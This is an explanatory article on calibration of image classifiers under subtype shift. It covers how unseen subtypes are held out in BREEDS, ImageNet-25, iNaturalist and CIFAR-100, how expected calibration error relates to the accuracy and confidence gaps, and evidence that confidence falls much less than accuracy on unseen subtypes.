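# Do image classifiers stay overconfident on subtypes they have never seen?

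## What is an unseen subtype, and what does it mean for confidence to be right?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that learns from example pictures to give a new picture one label from a fixed list, along with a probability for that label. If every dog in the training pictures was a poodle or a terrier, a Dalmatian is a subtype the classifier has never seen, but the right label is still "dog". Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, used this example to explain their tests, in which standard networks made many more mistakes on new subcategories than on old ones. Those extra mistakes would do less harm if the probabilities fell along with the accuracy, because users could then have a person check the doubtful pictures. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in the preprint *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, measured whether the probabilities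 do fall.

The broad category the classifier has to name, here "dog", is a *supertype*. A finer category inside it, such as a breed or a species, is a *subtype*. A subtype is *seen* if the training pictures included it and *unseen* otherwise, and *subtype shift* is the change from testing on seen subtypes to testing on unseen ones. A test on seen subtypes still uses new photographs, but of breeds that were in the training pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) draw the seen/unseen distinction in an appendix to *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, where they remark that people who come across an unfamiliar species of bird still know that it is a bird.

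Unseen subtypes come up in ordinary use. Li and Hoiem (2018), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, mention a plant recogniser whose makers had trouble collecting species from outside their own region, and a construction equipment recogniser that has to handle vehicle models released after the software. They also measured calibration error on unseen breeds of cat and dog, so Su and colleagues overstate when they claim that nobody had explored calibration under this kind of novelty.

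Su and colleagues define the setting formally. There are $K$ subtypes, sorted into $J$ supertypes that do not overlap, and a function $g$ gives the supertype of each subtype, so that $g(\text{Dalmatian}) = \text{dog}$. The seen subtypes form a set $S$ and all the others a set $U$. One condition ties the two sets together:

$$g(S) = g(U) = \{1, \dots, J\}$$

Every supertype has at least one subtype in training and at least one that appears only in testing. Without a subtype in training, the test would be unfair, because a network cannot learn the label "bear" from data that contain no bears. The network chooses only among supertypes, so the correct answer for a Dalmatian is "dog".

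Santurkar and colleagues tested whether the right answer stays obvious to people. They showed annotators pictures from two supertypes, grouped but unnamed, and asked them to assign further pictures to one group or the other. When the further pictures came from unseen subtypes, accuracy dropped only slightly, and on two of the four tasks the drop was within the margin of error. These scores are not a directly comparable target for networks, because the annotators chose between two groups at a time, while a network on the same tasks chooses among 13 to 30. The annotators could also draw on a lifetime of seeing animals, even with the names hidden. But the scores do indicate that the pictures contain enough information for the right answer.

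### Changes that resemble subtype shift

A *corruption*, such as fog or heavy JPEG compression added to a photo of a poodle, lowers the image quality but leaves the subtype the same. Hendrycks and Dietterich built the standard collection, with 15 types of synthetic damage at five severities each. In a subtype shift, the images are as sharp as those in the training set but show subtypes the classifier has never seen.

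Some pictures have no correct label among the classifier's options. Li and Hoiem give the example of a pizza shown to a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog", and they exclude such cases. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, illustrate the distinction with a classifier that separates apes from bears. An ape of an unfamiliar breed still has a correct label, but a meerkat or a house number does not. Researchers usually treat images without a correct label as a problem of *out-of-distribution detection*, where the system should decline to answer. For the unfamiliar ape, an answer can be right or wrong, so it makes sense to ask how often the classifier is right and whether its probabilities match that figure.

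The hardest change to keep apart is a subtype that is rare in training but present. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separate the two cases with a formula. Write $y$ for the label, $x_{\text{core}}$ for the features that make something a dog, and $a$ for an attribute such as the breed. With a common breed $a$ and a rare breed $a'$, training has

$$p_{\text{train}}(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) \gg p_{\text{train}}(a' \mid y, x_{\text{core}}),$$

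which they call attribute imbalance. If the breed is absent, the probability is exactly zero in training and positive in testing, which they call attribute generalization. They put Living-17, one of the BREEDS tasks, in this category.

Absent subtypes differ from rare ones in both practice and theory. A developer can give a rare breed more weight in training, but reweighting can't help a breed with no training pictures. The framework of Yang and colleagues predicts *lower* confidence on rare subtypes, through the ratio of $p(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})$ to $p(a \mid x_{\text{core}})$. For an absent breed, both terms are zero in training, so the ratio is undefined. The framework then makes no prediction about confidence, which has to be measured instead.

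Papers use the term "subpopulation shift" inconsistently. In BREEDS it means wholly unseen subtypes, but in the widely used WILDS benchmark it means changed frequencies of known groups, as Jaeger and colleagues warn in a footnote.

### From scores to confidence

Su and colleagues illustrate their worry with a toy example. A network learns "vehicle" from airplanes and cars, and "animal" from birds and cats. It then correctly labels a ship "vehicle" and incorrectly labels a deer "vehicle", with equal confidence. The network computes this confidence in its last step.

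For each picture the network computes one real number per supertype, called a *logit*. Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{J} e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the logit of supertype $j$. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 for dog, cat and bear become probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The classifier answers with the most probable supertype, and its *confidence* is the probability of that supertype, 84% in this case.

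The probabilities always sum to one over the supertypes on the list, whatever the picture shows, so the output has no separate entry for "a dog, but of an unfamiliar kind". Confidence also depends on the scale of the logits. If all three double, to 8, 4 and 2, the answer is still "dog" but the confidence rises to 98%. A network can therefore become more or less confident without changing any of its answers. Temperature scaling, a common way to correct confidence, does this by dividing all the logits by the same number.

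### When is confidence right?

A single prediction cannot show whether 84% was the right number, since the animal either is a dog or is not. The test needs many predictions. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it this way: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. A classifier is *calibrated* if this holds at every level of confidence:

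$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p$$

This condition concerns only the label with the highest probability. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) contrasts it with a stricter condition, which requires the probability of every label to be right. For example, 30% of the pictures given a 30% probability of "cat" must be cats.

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. For example, a program that guesses at random among 20 equally common supertypes, with 5% confidence in every guess, is perfectly calibrated. Calibration also depends on the population of pictures over which the probability in the definition is taken. A classifier may be calibrated on poodles and terriers but badly miscalibrated on Dalmatians, even though its weights and formula haven't changed.

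Calibration is usually shown with a *reliability diagram*, which *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) traces to work by Murphy and Winkler in the 1970s. The diagram groups predictions into bins of similar confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate *overconfidence*, meaning that mean confidence is higher than accuracy. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a few images.

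The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number and takes the bin sizes into account. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

where $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct predictions in a bin and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their mean confidence. Take an invented test of 100 pictures, all with a confidence of 82%, of which 61 are correct. They share one bin, and the ECE is 82 − 61 = 21 percentage points. Now add 300 pictures with a confidence of 97%, of which 291 are correct. That bin has no error at all, and the ECE of the whole set drops to a quarter of 21, or 5.25 points, although the classifier is no better on the original hundred.

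Su and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width and acknowledge that the estimate is biased, more so when bins hold few pictures. The bias arises because the ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's error, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. If a perfectly calibrated classifier puts ten pictures in a bin at 80% confidence, exactly eight will be correct only about 30% of the time; the rest of the time, the bin adds to the ECE. When a bin's true accuracy is far from its confidence, chance errors mostly average out. This suggests that the bias inflates the ECE more on seen subtypes, where calibration is better, than on unseen ones, which would make the difference between the two look too small.

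### Three gaps and how they fit together

To compare seen with unseen subtypes, Su and colleagues report three differences, all in percentage points:

$$\Delta_{\text{acc}} = \text{acc}_S - \text{acc}_U, \qquad \Delta_{\text{conf}} = \text{conf}_S - \text{conf}_U, \qquad \Delta_{\text{cal}} = \text{ECE}_U - \text{ECE}_S$$

These are the *accuracy gap*, the *confidence gap* and the *calibration gap*. The calibration gap reverses the order of subtraction because a higher ECE is worse. All three gaps are therefore positive when accuracy and confidence fall and ECE rises.

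The calibration gap is nearly determined by the other two. Suppose that every bin is overconfident. Then $|\text{acc} - \text{conf}|$ is simply $\text{conf} - \text{acc}$ in each bin, and the weighted sum over bins gives back the averages over the whole test set:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr) = \text{conf} - \text{acc}$$

If this holds on both seen and unseen subtypes, subtraction yields

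$$\Delta_{\text{cal}} = (\text{conf}_U - \text{acc}_U) - (\text{conf}_S - \text{acc}_S) = \Delta_{\text{acc}} - \Delta_{\text{conf}}$$

Suppose the 100 pictures above, with 61% accuracy and 82% confidence, all show unseen subtypes, and the same classifier has 90% accuracy and 93% confidence on seen ones. The accuracy gap is then 29 points and the confidence gap is 11. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 21 points on unseen subtypes and by 3 on seen ones, so the calibration gap is 18 points, which equals the accuracy gap minus the confidence gap. For the calibration gap to be near zero, confidence would also have had to fall by about 29 points.

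The identity fails when some bins are underconfident. If a classifier labels 100 pictures at 60% confidence and 100 at 90%, and gets 75 right in each group, its mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%. It has no net overconfidence, but its ECE is 15 points. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a check that compares the ordinary ECE with a signed version, which omits the absolute value. If the signed version is smaller in magnitude, the classifier is overconfident at some levels of confidence and underconfident at others. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) advises against reporting the signed version alone, because a low value can mean either that the classifier is well calibrated or that its overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out.

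An exact version of the identity covers these cases too. Let $u$ be the part of the ECE that comes from underconfident bins. These bins enter the ECE with a plus and the difference $\text{conf} - \text{acc}$ with a minus, so the ECE equals $\text{conf} - \text{acc} + 2u$, and

$$\Delta_{\text{cal}} = \Delta_{\text{acc}} - \Delta_{\text{conf}} + 2(u_U - u_S)$$

*V-ECE* (2026) proves the corresponding split into an overconfident and an underconfident part for two-class problems, without bins.

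The correction is tiny in Su and colleagues' results. Across their 22 combinations of network and dataset, the calibration gap is always within 0.7 points of the accuracy gap minus the confidence gap. The largest difference is for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on Living-17. Its confidence on seen subtypes exceeds its accuracy by 4.4 points while its ECE is 5.2, which implies about 0.4 points of underconfidence at some confidence levels. For these networks, a large calibration gap therefore shows only that accuracy fell more than confidence did, which the other two gaps already show.

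The calibration gap can be misleading when a classifier is underconfident on seen subtypes. Suppose its average confidence is 80% on both seen and unseen subtypes, while its accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. If it is underconfident in every confidence bin on seen subtypes and overconfident in every bin on unseen ones, the ECE is 10 points for both and the calibration gap is zero, even though confidence did not fall with accuracy. Only the accuracy gap of 20 points and the confidence gap of 0 show this problem.

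Two other scores don't use bins. The *negative log-likelihood* is the average of $-\ln p$ over all pictures, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct supertype. A picture scores 0.69 if that probability is 50% and 4.6 if it is 1%. Because the score has no upper limit, a few confident mistakes can dominate the average, so Li and Hoiem clip all probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999. The *Brier score* takes the difference between each supertype's probability and the ideal answer (1 for the correct supertype and 0 for the rest), adds up the squared differences for each picture, and averages these sums over all pictures. In this form, which Su and colleagues use, a picture can score at most 2.

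Both scores measure calibration, but Jaeger and colleagues point out that they also improve when a classifier gives its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. When accuracy falls on unseen subtypes, both scores would normally rise even if confidence fell by the same amount. A rise can therefore support a calibration gap found with the ECE, but cannot establish one by itself.

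## How are subtypes held out in ImageNet, BREEDS, iNaturalist and CIFAR-100?

To test a classifier on unseen subtypes, researchers take an image dataset with fine labels, group those labels into supertypes, and keep some of the subtypes out of training. The test makes the classifier look worse than it is if a supertype groups things that don't look alike, and better than it is if an "unseen" subtype was in training under another name.

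Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, used the term *subtype robustness* for accuracy on held-out subtypes. They tested it on three collections and did not measure confidence.

Icons-50 is a set of 10,000 icons in 50 broad classes from Apple, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Three networks trained without 50 of the subtypes, such as the duck icons in the class "bird", named the right broad class for 57.5%, 58.7% and 60.0% of the held-out icons. Shake-Shake regularisation, which randomly varies how much each branch of a network contributes during training, raised the best score to 63.6%. When the held-out icons were only different versions of icons in the training set, such as a football from another Android release, the same three types of network scored 97% to 98%. The low scores on new subtypes are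 therefore not due to a general shortage of training data, although the test on different versions was easy because successive versions of an icon can look very alike.

CIFAR-100 contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 100 classes, grouped into 20 supertypes of five classes each. Hendrycks and Dietterich held out one, two, three or four of the five classes in every supertype and averaged the results. The error rate was 59.7% on held-out classes, compared with 13.2% on seen classes. This average combines tests of very different difficulty, because a network may have learned a supertype from four of its classes or from only one.

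Hendrycks and Dietterich used ImageNet for their largest test. ImageNet is a collection of photographs labelled with entries from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms by meaning and arranges the meanings in a hierarchy. The full collection has roughly 22,000 classes, and papers call it ImageNet-22K or ImageNet-21K. Most research uses ImageNet-1K, a subset with 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich picked 25 broad types by hand, including bird, footwear and beverage. They counted a subtype as seen if it was in ImageNet-1K, and as unseen if it was only in ImageNet-22K. A network pretrained on ImageNet-1K has not trained on the unseen classes, so they could use existing networks and only had to fine-tune them to name the 25 types. All the networks were clearly less accurate on unseen subtypes. In their 2019 revision they retrained only the last layer, and the gap remained.

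### How BREEDS builds supertypes

The 25 broad types are unmodified WordNet entries. Santurkar and colleagues give three reasons why such entries can make poor supertypes. First, WordNet groups words by meaning, so an umbrella and a roof are both "coverings" although they look nothing alike. Second, its level of detail is uneven, and the branch under "dog" is 25 times as large as the one under "cat". Third, an entry can have several parents, which makes supertypes overlap. In an earlier automatic grouping of ImageNet classes, "covering" and "commodity" shared 49 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich avoided the most abstract groupings by choosing their types by hand, but the uneven level of detail remained.

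Santurkar and colleagues edited the hierarchy by hand. They deleted entries that convey nothing visual and attached their children to other parents. They collapsed redundant levels and inserted dummy levels where a category sat too high, so that "dog", "cat" and "flower" were at the same depth. They also dropped ImageNet classes that did not fit anywhere. In the finished hierarchy, every class has exactly one parent.

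A short program can then create a task:

1. Choose a depth in the hierarchy and take every category at that depth as a supertype.
2. Discard supertypes that have too few ImageNet-1K classes under them.
3. Draw the same number of classes at random for each remaining supertype.
4. Split these classes at random, half for training and half for testing.

In the Living-17 task, for example, the program selected four types of bear. It put sloth bears and American black bears in the training set, and brown bears and polar bears in the test set for unseen subtypes.

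Santurkar and colleagues built four tasks this way. The table gives their accuracies for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, after standard training.

| Task | Supertypes | Subtypes per supertype (seen + unseen) | Accuracy on seen subtypes | Accuracy on unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 10 + 10 | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 4 + 4 | 89.3% | 51.2% |
| Living-17 | 17 | 2 + 2 | 92.4% | 58.2% |
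| Non-living-26 | 26 | 2 + 2 | 88.1% | 41.8% |

ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 29 to 46 percentage points on unseen subtypes, and most of the other networks also lost more than 30 points. Networks that were more accurate on seen subtypes generally kept a larger share of that accuracy on unseen ones. The losses can't be compared across tasks because the number and breadth of the supertypes and the amount of training data all change together.

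### What people and retrained networks can do

In the human test, annotators saw 20 example pictures from each of two groups and then sorted 12 new ones. For a fairer comparison with people, Santurkar and colleagues also scored their best network, DenseNet-121, on pairs of supertypes, counting an answer as correct if the network gave the right supertype a higher probability than the other. The network beat the annotators on seen subtypes but did worse than them on unseen ones. The annotators also did better with the BREEDS supertypes than with groups taken directly from WordNet, which suggests that the manual editing helped.

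Santurkar and colleagues then tried training methods that make networks less sensitive to image changes. They judged each method by the ratio of accuracy on unseen subtypes to accuracy on seen ones, and none improved it by more than a few percentage points. The two that helped slightly were adversarial training, which adds tiny pixel changes chosen to cause mistakes, and random erasing, which blanks out part of each picture. With random erasing, a ResNet-18's accuracy on the unseen subtypes of Living-17 rose from 58.2% to 59.6%, a gain smaller than the margin of error of about 2.3 points. Training with random pixel noise lowered that accuracy to 46.2%, and training on artistically restyled pictures lowered it to 44.0%.

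Retraining the last layer on labelled pictures of the unseen subtypes had a much larger effect. On Living-17, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 58.2% to 86.0%. The earlier layers had therefore learned features that separate most of the new animals into the right groups, and much of the drop in accuracy came from how the last layer turned those features into labels. The 86% is somewhat inflated because Santurkar and colleagues chose the learning rate by test accuracy. Retraining also can't help with subtypes that are truly new, since it requires labelled pictures of them.

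Santurkar and colleagues compared random splits with easier ones, where seen and unseen subtypes are close together in the hierarchy, and harder ones, where they are far apart. Accuracy on unseen subtypes was considerably lower with the harder splits, while accuracy on seen ones hardly changed.

### The splits behind the calibration results

Su and colleagues took over the ImageNet test and two of the BREEDS tasks, and made their own splits of iNaturalist and CIFAR-100.

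| Benchmark | Supertypes | Seen subtypes | Unseen subtypes | Training images | Test images (seen / unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 25 | 383 | 3,872 | about 489,000 | 7,179 / 7,500 |
| Living-17 | 17 | 34 | 34 | 39,780 | 1,700 / 1,700 |
| Nonliving-26 | 26 | 52 | 52 | 60,108 | 2,600 / 2,600 |
| iNaturalist-25 | 25 | 3,427 | 3,427 | about 171,000 | about 34,000 each |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 30,000 | 6,000 / 4,000 |

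In the main experiments, every network is trained from scratch on the supertype labels. This is essential on BREEDS because the unseen subtypes are ImageNet-1K classes, so a network pretrained on ImageNet-1K has already seen all of them.

**ImageNet-25** supertypes vary widely in how many subtypes they have. "Dog" has 117 seen subtypes, nearly a third of the total, while "fungus" and "beverage" have one each. Su and colleagues leave this imbalance in the training data but balance the test sets by supertype, so that dogs do not dominate the averages. The 7,500 test pictures of unseen subtypes average about two per subtype, which is enough to estimate accuracy for a whole supertype but not to identify which unseen subtypes cause the errors.

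Su and colleagues attribute the imbalance to ImageNet-1K and list two seen bears and nine seen insects. But the published BREEDS class lists, which draw only on ImageNet-1K, contain four bears and at least 17 insects, all of which should count as seen under Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule. Su and colleagues do not explain why they list fewer. The discrepancy matters for any analysis that relates overconfidence to the number of seen subtypes.

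**Living-17 and Nonliving-26** use the published BREEDS splits, so their accuracies can be checked against independent results. Su and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost 32 points of accuracy on unseen subtypes in Living-17 and 39 in Nonliving-26. Santurkar and colleagues, who trained for five times as many passes through the data, reported drops of 34 and 46 points. The large drop is therefore reproducible, though its exact size depends on the training.

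Both groups used a single random split for their main results. Each of the 17 supertypes in Living-17 has four subtypes, which can be divided into two seen and two unseen in six ways. Su and colleagues repeated their training with a second random seed, but they changed only the network's initial weights and kept the same split. They therefore did not measure how much the results would vary with a different split, for example if the polar bear had been in training and the sloth bear had not.

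**iNaturalist-25** comes from iNat2021, which contains 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers upload and identify pictures of wildlife. The supertypes are biological orders, a rank above family. Beetles are one order and owls are another. Su and colleagues kept the 25 orders with more than 100 species each, which span three kingdoms, and trained on half of the species in each order. They used 50 training pictures and 10 test pictures per species.

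An order in iNaturalist-25 has 137 seen species on average, while a supertype in Living-17 has two seen subtypes. Many unseen species therefore probably have a close relative in the training set, perhaps in the same genus. This makes iNaturalist-25 an easier test than the others, so a smaller loss of accuracy on it would not show that networks handle wildlife better than furniture or vehicles.

**CIFAR-100** has three seen and two unseen classes in each supertype. Su and colleagues treat it as a sanity check because its images are tiny. Some of its official supertypes are also arbitrary. "Vehicles 1" includes the bus and the train, while "vehicles 2" includes the streetcar and the tractor. A network that has never seen a streetcar has no good basis for classifying one as "vehicles 2", so some of its errors there reflect the grouping.

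### Are the ImageNet-22K pictures a fair test?

BREEDS randomly selects which of the chosen subtypes are seen, while ImageNet-25 splits classes by whether they belong to ImageNet-1K. If the classes outside ImageNet-1K also have different kinds of pictures or worse labels, some of the measured loss comes from those differences rather than from unfamiliar subtypes.

The pictures themselves are probably similar. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) took unfamiliar images from ImageNet-22K because, it argues, that dataset was collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K. According to *In or Out?* (2023), ImageNet's makers searched the web for variations of each class's keywords, and people then checked the results against the class's definition.

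Two papers give more reason to doubt the labels. *In or Out?* examined five test sets that other researchers had drawn from ImageNet-21K to represent things outside ImageNet-1K. Between 20% and 53% of the pictures in each set did show an ImageNet-1K class. One cause is that an ImageNet-21K class can be a parent of an ImageNet-1K class. For example, WordNet places "beagle" under "hound", so pictures labelled only "hound" may well include beagles. *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (2021) points out that each picture has only one label, which isn't necessarily the most specific one available, so similar pictures can have labels from different levels of the hierarchy.

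*Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (2020) concludes that overlap between seen and unseen classes had only a small effect on its results. The paper applied networks trained on ImageNet-1K to pictures of supposedly unseen ImageNet-21K classes, and did the same in reverse. About 2.7% of the pictures received a prediction with over 99% confidence, and in several of these cases the unseen class had arguably been in the training data without its label. However, this check misses any overlap that produces lower-confidence predictions, so the 2.7% does not refute the much higher figures from *In or Out?*. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) still warns that ImageNet-1K classes appear in test sets meant to exclude them.

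None of these figures covers the 3,872 unseen subtypes of ImageNet-25, where label problems could distort the result in either direction. If a beagle is among the "unseen" dogs, the classifier will probably get it right, and the loss of accuracy will look too small. If a picture labelled as a type of bear shows no bear, even a sensible answer counts as an error, and the loss will look too large. Finding out which effect is larger would require manually checking a sample of the pictures.

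*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) sets up a comparison that could show whether the way pictures are collected matters. For all four BREEDS tasks, it includes unseen subtypes, newly collected pictures from a later ImageNet test set, and a combination of the two. Su and colleagues have no such comparison for ImageNet-22K.

### Why BREEDS and iNaturalist are less exposed

In BREEDS, the seen and unseen subtypes both come from ImageNet-1K and are split at random, so poor labels should affect both about equally on average. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) points out that benchmarks built on ImageNet-1K inherit its label problems. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) found that 12.3% of ImageNet-1K's wildlife pictures have the wrong label. Errors were especially common among reptiles, with rates above 25% in 40% of the reptile classes. Turtles, lizards and snakes are three of the supertypes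 in Living-17, one of the BREEDS benchmarks.

Many of these mistakes matter less when the classifier only has to name the supertype. If a picture of a sea snake is labeled "garter snake", "snake" is still the right answer, but the mistake puts an unseen subtype into the training set. Near-duplicate classes have the same effect. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) notes that a few ImageNet classes cannot be told apart, and *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset by Model Consensus* (2021) lists "laptop" and "notebook" as equivalent. In Nonliving-26, laptops are seen and notebooks are unseen. Leaks like these make the test easier, so they cannot explain why networks lose 30 points or more.

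Odd supertypes are a better candidate for explaining the drop in accuracy on unseen subtypes. In Nonliving-26, a network must classify a parking meter as a timepiece after training on digital watches and stopwatches, and a recreational vehicle as a bus after training on trolleybuses and minibuses. It is also one of the two BREEDS tasks on which human annotators were measurably less accurate on unseen subtypes. Living-17 has more natural groups, and people did about as well on its unseen subtypes as on its seen ones, but ResNet-50 still lost 34 points.

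Volunteers label the iNaturalist photographs. *Benchmarking Representation Learning for Natural World Image Collections* (2021), which introduced iNat2021, reports that small checks against experts leave it unclear whether the labels are closer to 85% or 95% correct. These figures are for species. The taxonomic order should be right much more often, because people are more likely to confuse two similar beetles than a beetle and an owl. Seen and unseen species come from the same pool of photographs. If confidence stays too high on BREEDS and iNaturalist as well as on ImageNet-25, the labels of ImageNet-22K cannot be the main reason.

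## Does confidence fall when accuracy falls on unseen subtypes?

Confidence falls on unseen subtypes, but by much less than accuracy, so classifiers are overconfident there. Three research groups have found evidence of this in networks they trained themselves. The earliest were Li and Hoiem in 2018, before the BREEDS benchmark existed.

### Breeds, animals and ages

Li and Hoiem used a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. They pretrained it on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, and then trained it separately for each task. For telling cats from dogs, they trained it on 20 dog breeds and 9 cat breeds, and added 5 other dog breeds and 3 other cat breeds to the test. For sorting animals into mammals, birds, fish and "herptiles" (reptiles and amphibians), they trained it on half of the ImageNet classes in each group and used the other half only for testing. For classifying faces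 as male or female, they trained it on people aged 18 to 59, and the unseen subtypes were younger and older people.

The table gives averages over ten training runs, before any correction of the confidences.

| Task | Wrong answers (seen → unseen) | ECE in points (seen → unseen) | Wrong answers among predictions with at least 99% confidence (seen → unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 1.6% → 9.5% | 1.0 → 7.8 | 0.4% → 5.3% |
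| Animal group | 10.4% → 29.1% | 4.8 → 18.7 | 1.3% → 8.7% |
| Male or female | 2.8% → 14.7% | 1.3 → 10.9 | 0.5% → 6.0% |

The last column shows E99, a measure Li and Hoiem devised of the error rate among predictions made with at least 99% confidence. If a classifier is calibrated, fewer than 1% of these predictions should be wrong. The network met that standard on seen breeds and ages and narrowly missed it on seen animals. On unseen subtypes, its error rate was five to nine times the 1% limit. This matters for anyone who plans to accept the most confident answers automatically and check only the rest. Li and Hoiem print examples of pets of unseen breeds that the network put in the wrong species with a confidence that rounds to 100%.

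They did not report mean confidence, but subtracting the rise in calibration error (ECE) from the fall in accuracy gives an estimate of how far it fell. For cats and dogs, accuracy fell by 8.0 points and ECE rose by 6.8, so confidence fell by only about 1.2 points. For animals, confidence fell by about 4.8 points and accuracy by 18.7. For faces, confidence fell by about 2.4 points and accuracy by 11.9. Confidence therefore fell by about 15% to 26% as much as accuracy did. These estimates may be off because some bins may have been underconfident.

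Li and Hoiem repeated the face task with DenseNet-161, a much deeper network, and got nearly the same result, with ECE rising from 1.3 to 11.4 points. They also ran a fourth task in which the kinds of object stayed the same and only the photo collection changed, and ECE rose only from 0.5 to 1.0 points. This is weak evidence that new subtypes, rather than new photographs, raise calibration error. In the fourth task, the classifier decides which of 20 objects a picture contains, and for most of them the answer is an easy "no", so calibration error should be low whatever the pictures show.

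The tests were also small, with only eight unseen breeds and 4,000 training pictures for the animal classifier. Li and Hoiem split the animal classes by ImageNet number instead of at random. Related classes have neighbouring numbers, so the unseen animals were probably less like the seen ones than they would have been in a random split. These limits don't explain why confidence stayed so high, but they are reasons not to rely much on the exact percentages.

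### Five architectures on five benchmarks

Su and colleagues ran a larger test and reported confidence directly. They trained five architectures from scratch: AlexNet (from 2012), ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of small patches) and ConvNeXt-T (a convolutional network from 2022). They used only AlexNet and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, so the test covered 22 combinations of network and benchmark. From each training run they kept the version of the network that did best on held-out pictures of *seen* subtypes, so the unseen subtypes did not influence the choice.

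The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 on the other benchmarks. The last column is the confidence gap divided by the accuracy gap. It would be 100% if confidence fell as much as accuracy, and 0% if confidence did not fall at all.

| Benchmark | Accuracy (seen → unseen) | Confidence (seen → unseen) | ECE (seen → unseen) | Confidence gap as a share of accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
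| CIFAR-100 | 84.7 → 44.8 | 90.9 → 78.5 | 6.2 → 33.8 | 31% |
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0 → 60.7 | 93.4 → 82.3 | 2.5 → 21.7 | 37% |
| Living-17 | 89.2 → 56.8 | 93.4 → 84.4 | 4.5 → 27.6 | 27% |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0 → 45.3 | 88.1 → 71.8 | 4.4 → 26.5 | 42% |
| iNaturalist-25 | 76.2 → 63.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 10.3 → 19.3 | 29% |

In the ImageNet-25 row, ResNet-50 is right 91.0% of the time on seen subtypes with a mean confidence of 93.4%, which is close to calibrated. On unseen subtypes, its accuracy is 30.3 points lower, but its confidence is only 11.2 points lower. Confidence therefore falls 19.1 points less than accuracy, which is close to the reported calibration gap of 19.2. The network's mean confidence of 82.3% on the 7,500 test images of unseen subtypes implies about 18 mistakes per 100 images, but it makes about 39.

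The other networks behave similarly. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-25 and the two BREEDS tasks, and by 7 to 13 points on iNaturalist-25. Confidence fell by 2 to 16 points, and ECE rose by 5 to 28. Confidence fell in all 22 combinations of network and dataset, but always by less than half as much as accuracy, ranging from 21% as much for AlexNet on CIFAR-100 to 44% for AlexNet on Nonliving-26. Su and colleagues write that confidence "barely follows" accuracy, which is fair for Living-17 but understates a 16-point fall on Nonliving-26.

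Odd supertypes cannot be the general explanation for the overconfidence, because ResNet-50 is also overconfident on Living-17, whose supertypes are more natural than those in Nonliving-26. Its accuracy and confidence both fall further on Nonliving-26, where the odd supertypes cause errors that no network could reasonably be expected to avoid. The calibration gap is slightly smaller there, at 22.1 points against 23.1 on Living-17.

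Wrong labels in ImageNet-22K may shift the ImageNet-25 figures somewhat, but they are not the main reason for the apparent overconfidence on unseen subtypes. A mislabelled test picture can look like overconfidence because it lowers measured accuracy without changing the network's confidence. But to explain the whole ImageNet-25 result, more than a fifth of the pictures of unseen subtypes would need to have the wrong *supertype* label while the network predicted the right one. The calibration gap is also larger on BREEDS, which is less exposed to this problem.

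### Is confidence more reliable on iNaturalist?

The calibration gap for ResNet-50 is 9.0 points on iNaturalist-25 and between 19 and 23 points on the other three benchmarks where it was tested. Read alone, that suggests its confidence copes better with new species than with new breeds or new furniture. The accuracy and confidence gaps point to a duller explanation. Write $r$ for the share in the last column of the table. When the bins are overconfident,

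$$\Delta_{\text{cal}} \approx \Delta_{\text{acc}} - \Delta_{\text{conf}} = (1 - r)\,\Delta_{\text{acc}}$$

so the calibration gap can be small because confidence follows accuracy closely ($r$ near 1) or because there was little accuracy to lose. On iNaturalist-25, accuracy fell by 12.6 points and confidence by 3.6, which makes $r$ about 0.29. On ImageNet-25, $r$ is 0.37. If confidence on iNaturalist-25 had followed accuracy as closely as it did on ImageNet-25, the calibration gap would have been 7.9 points instead of 9.0. The gap is small there because the accuracy loss is small.

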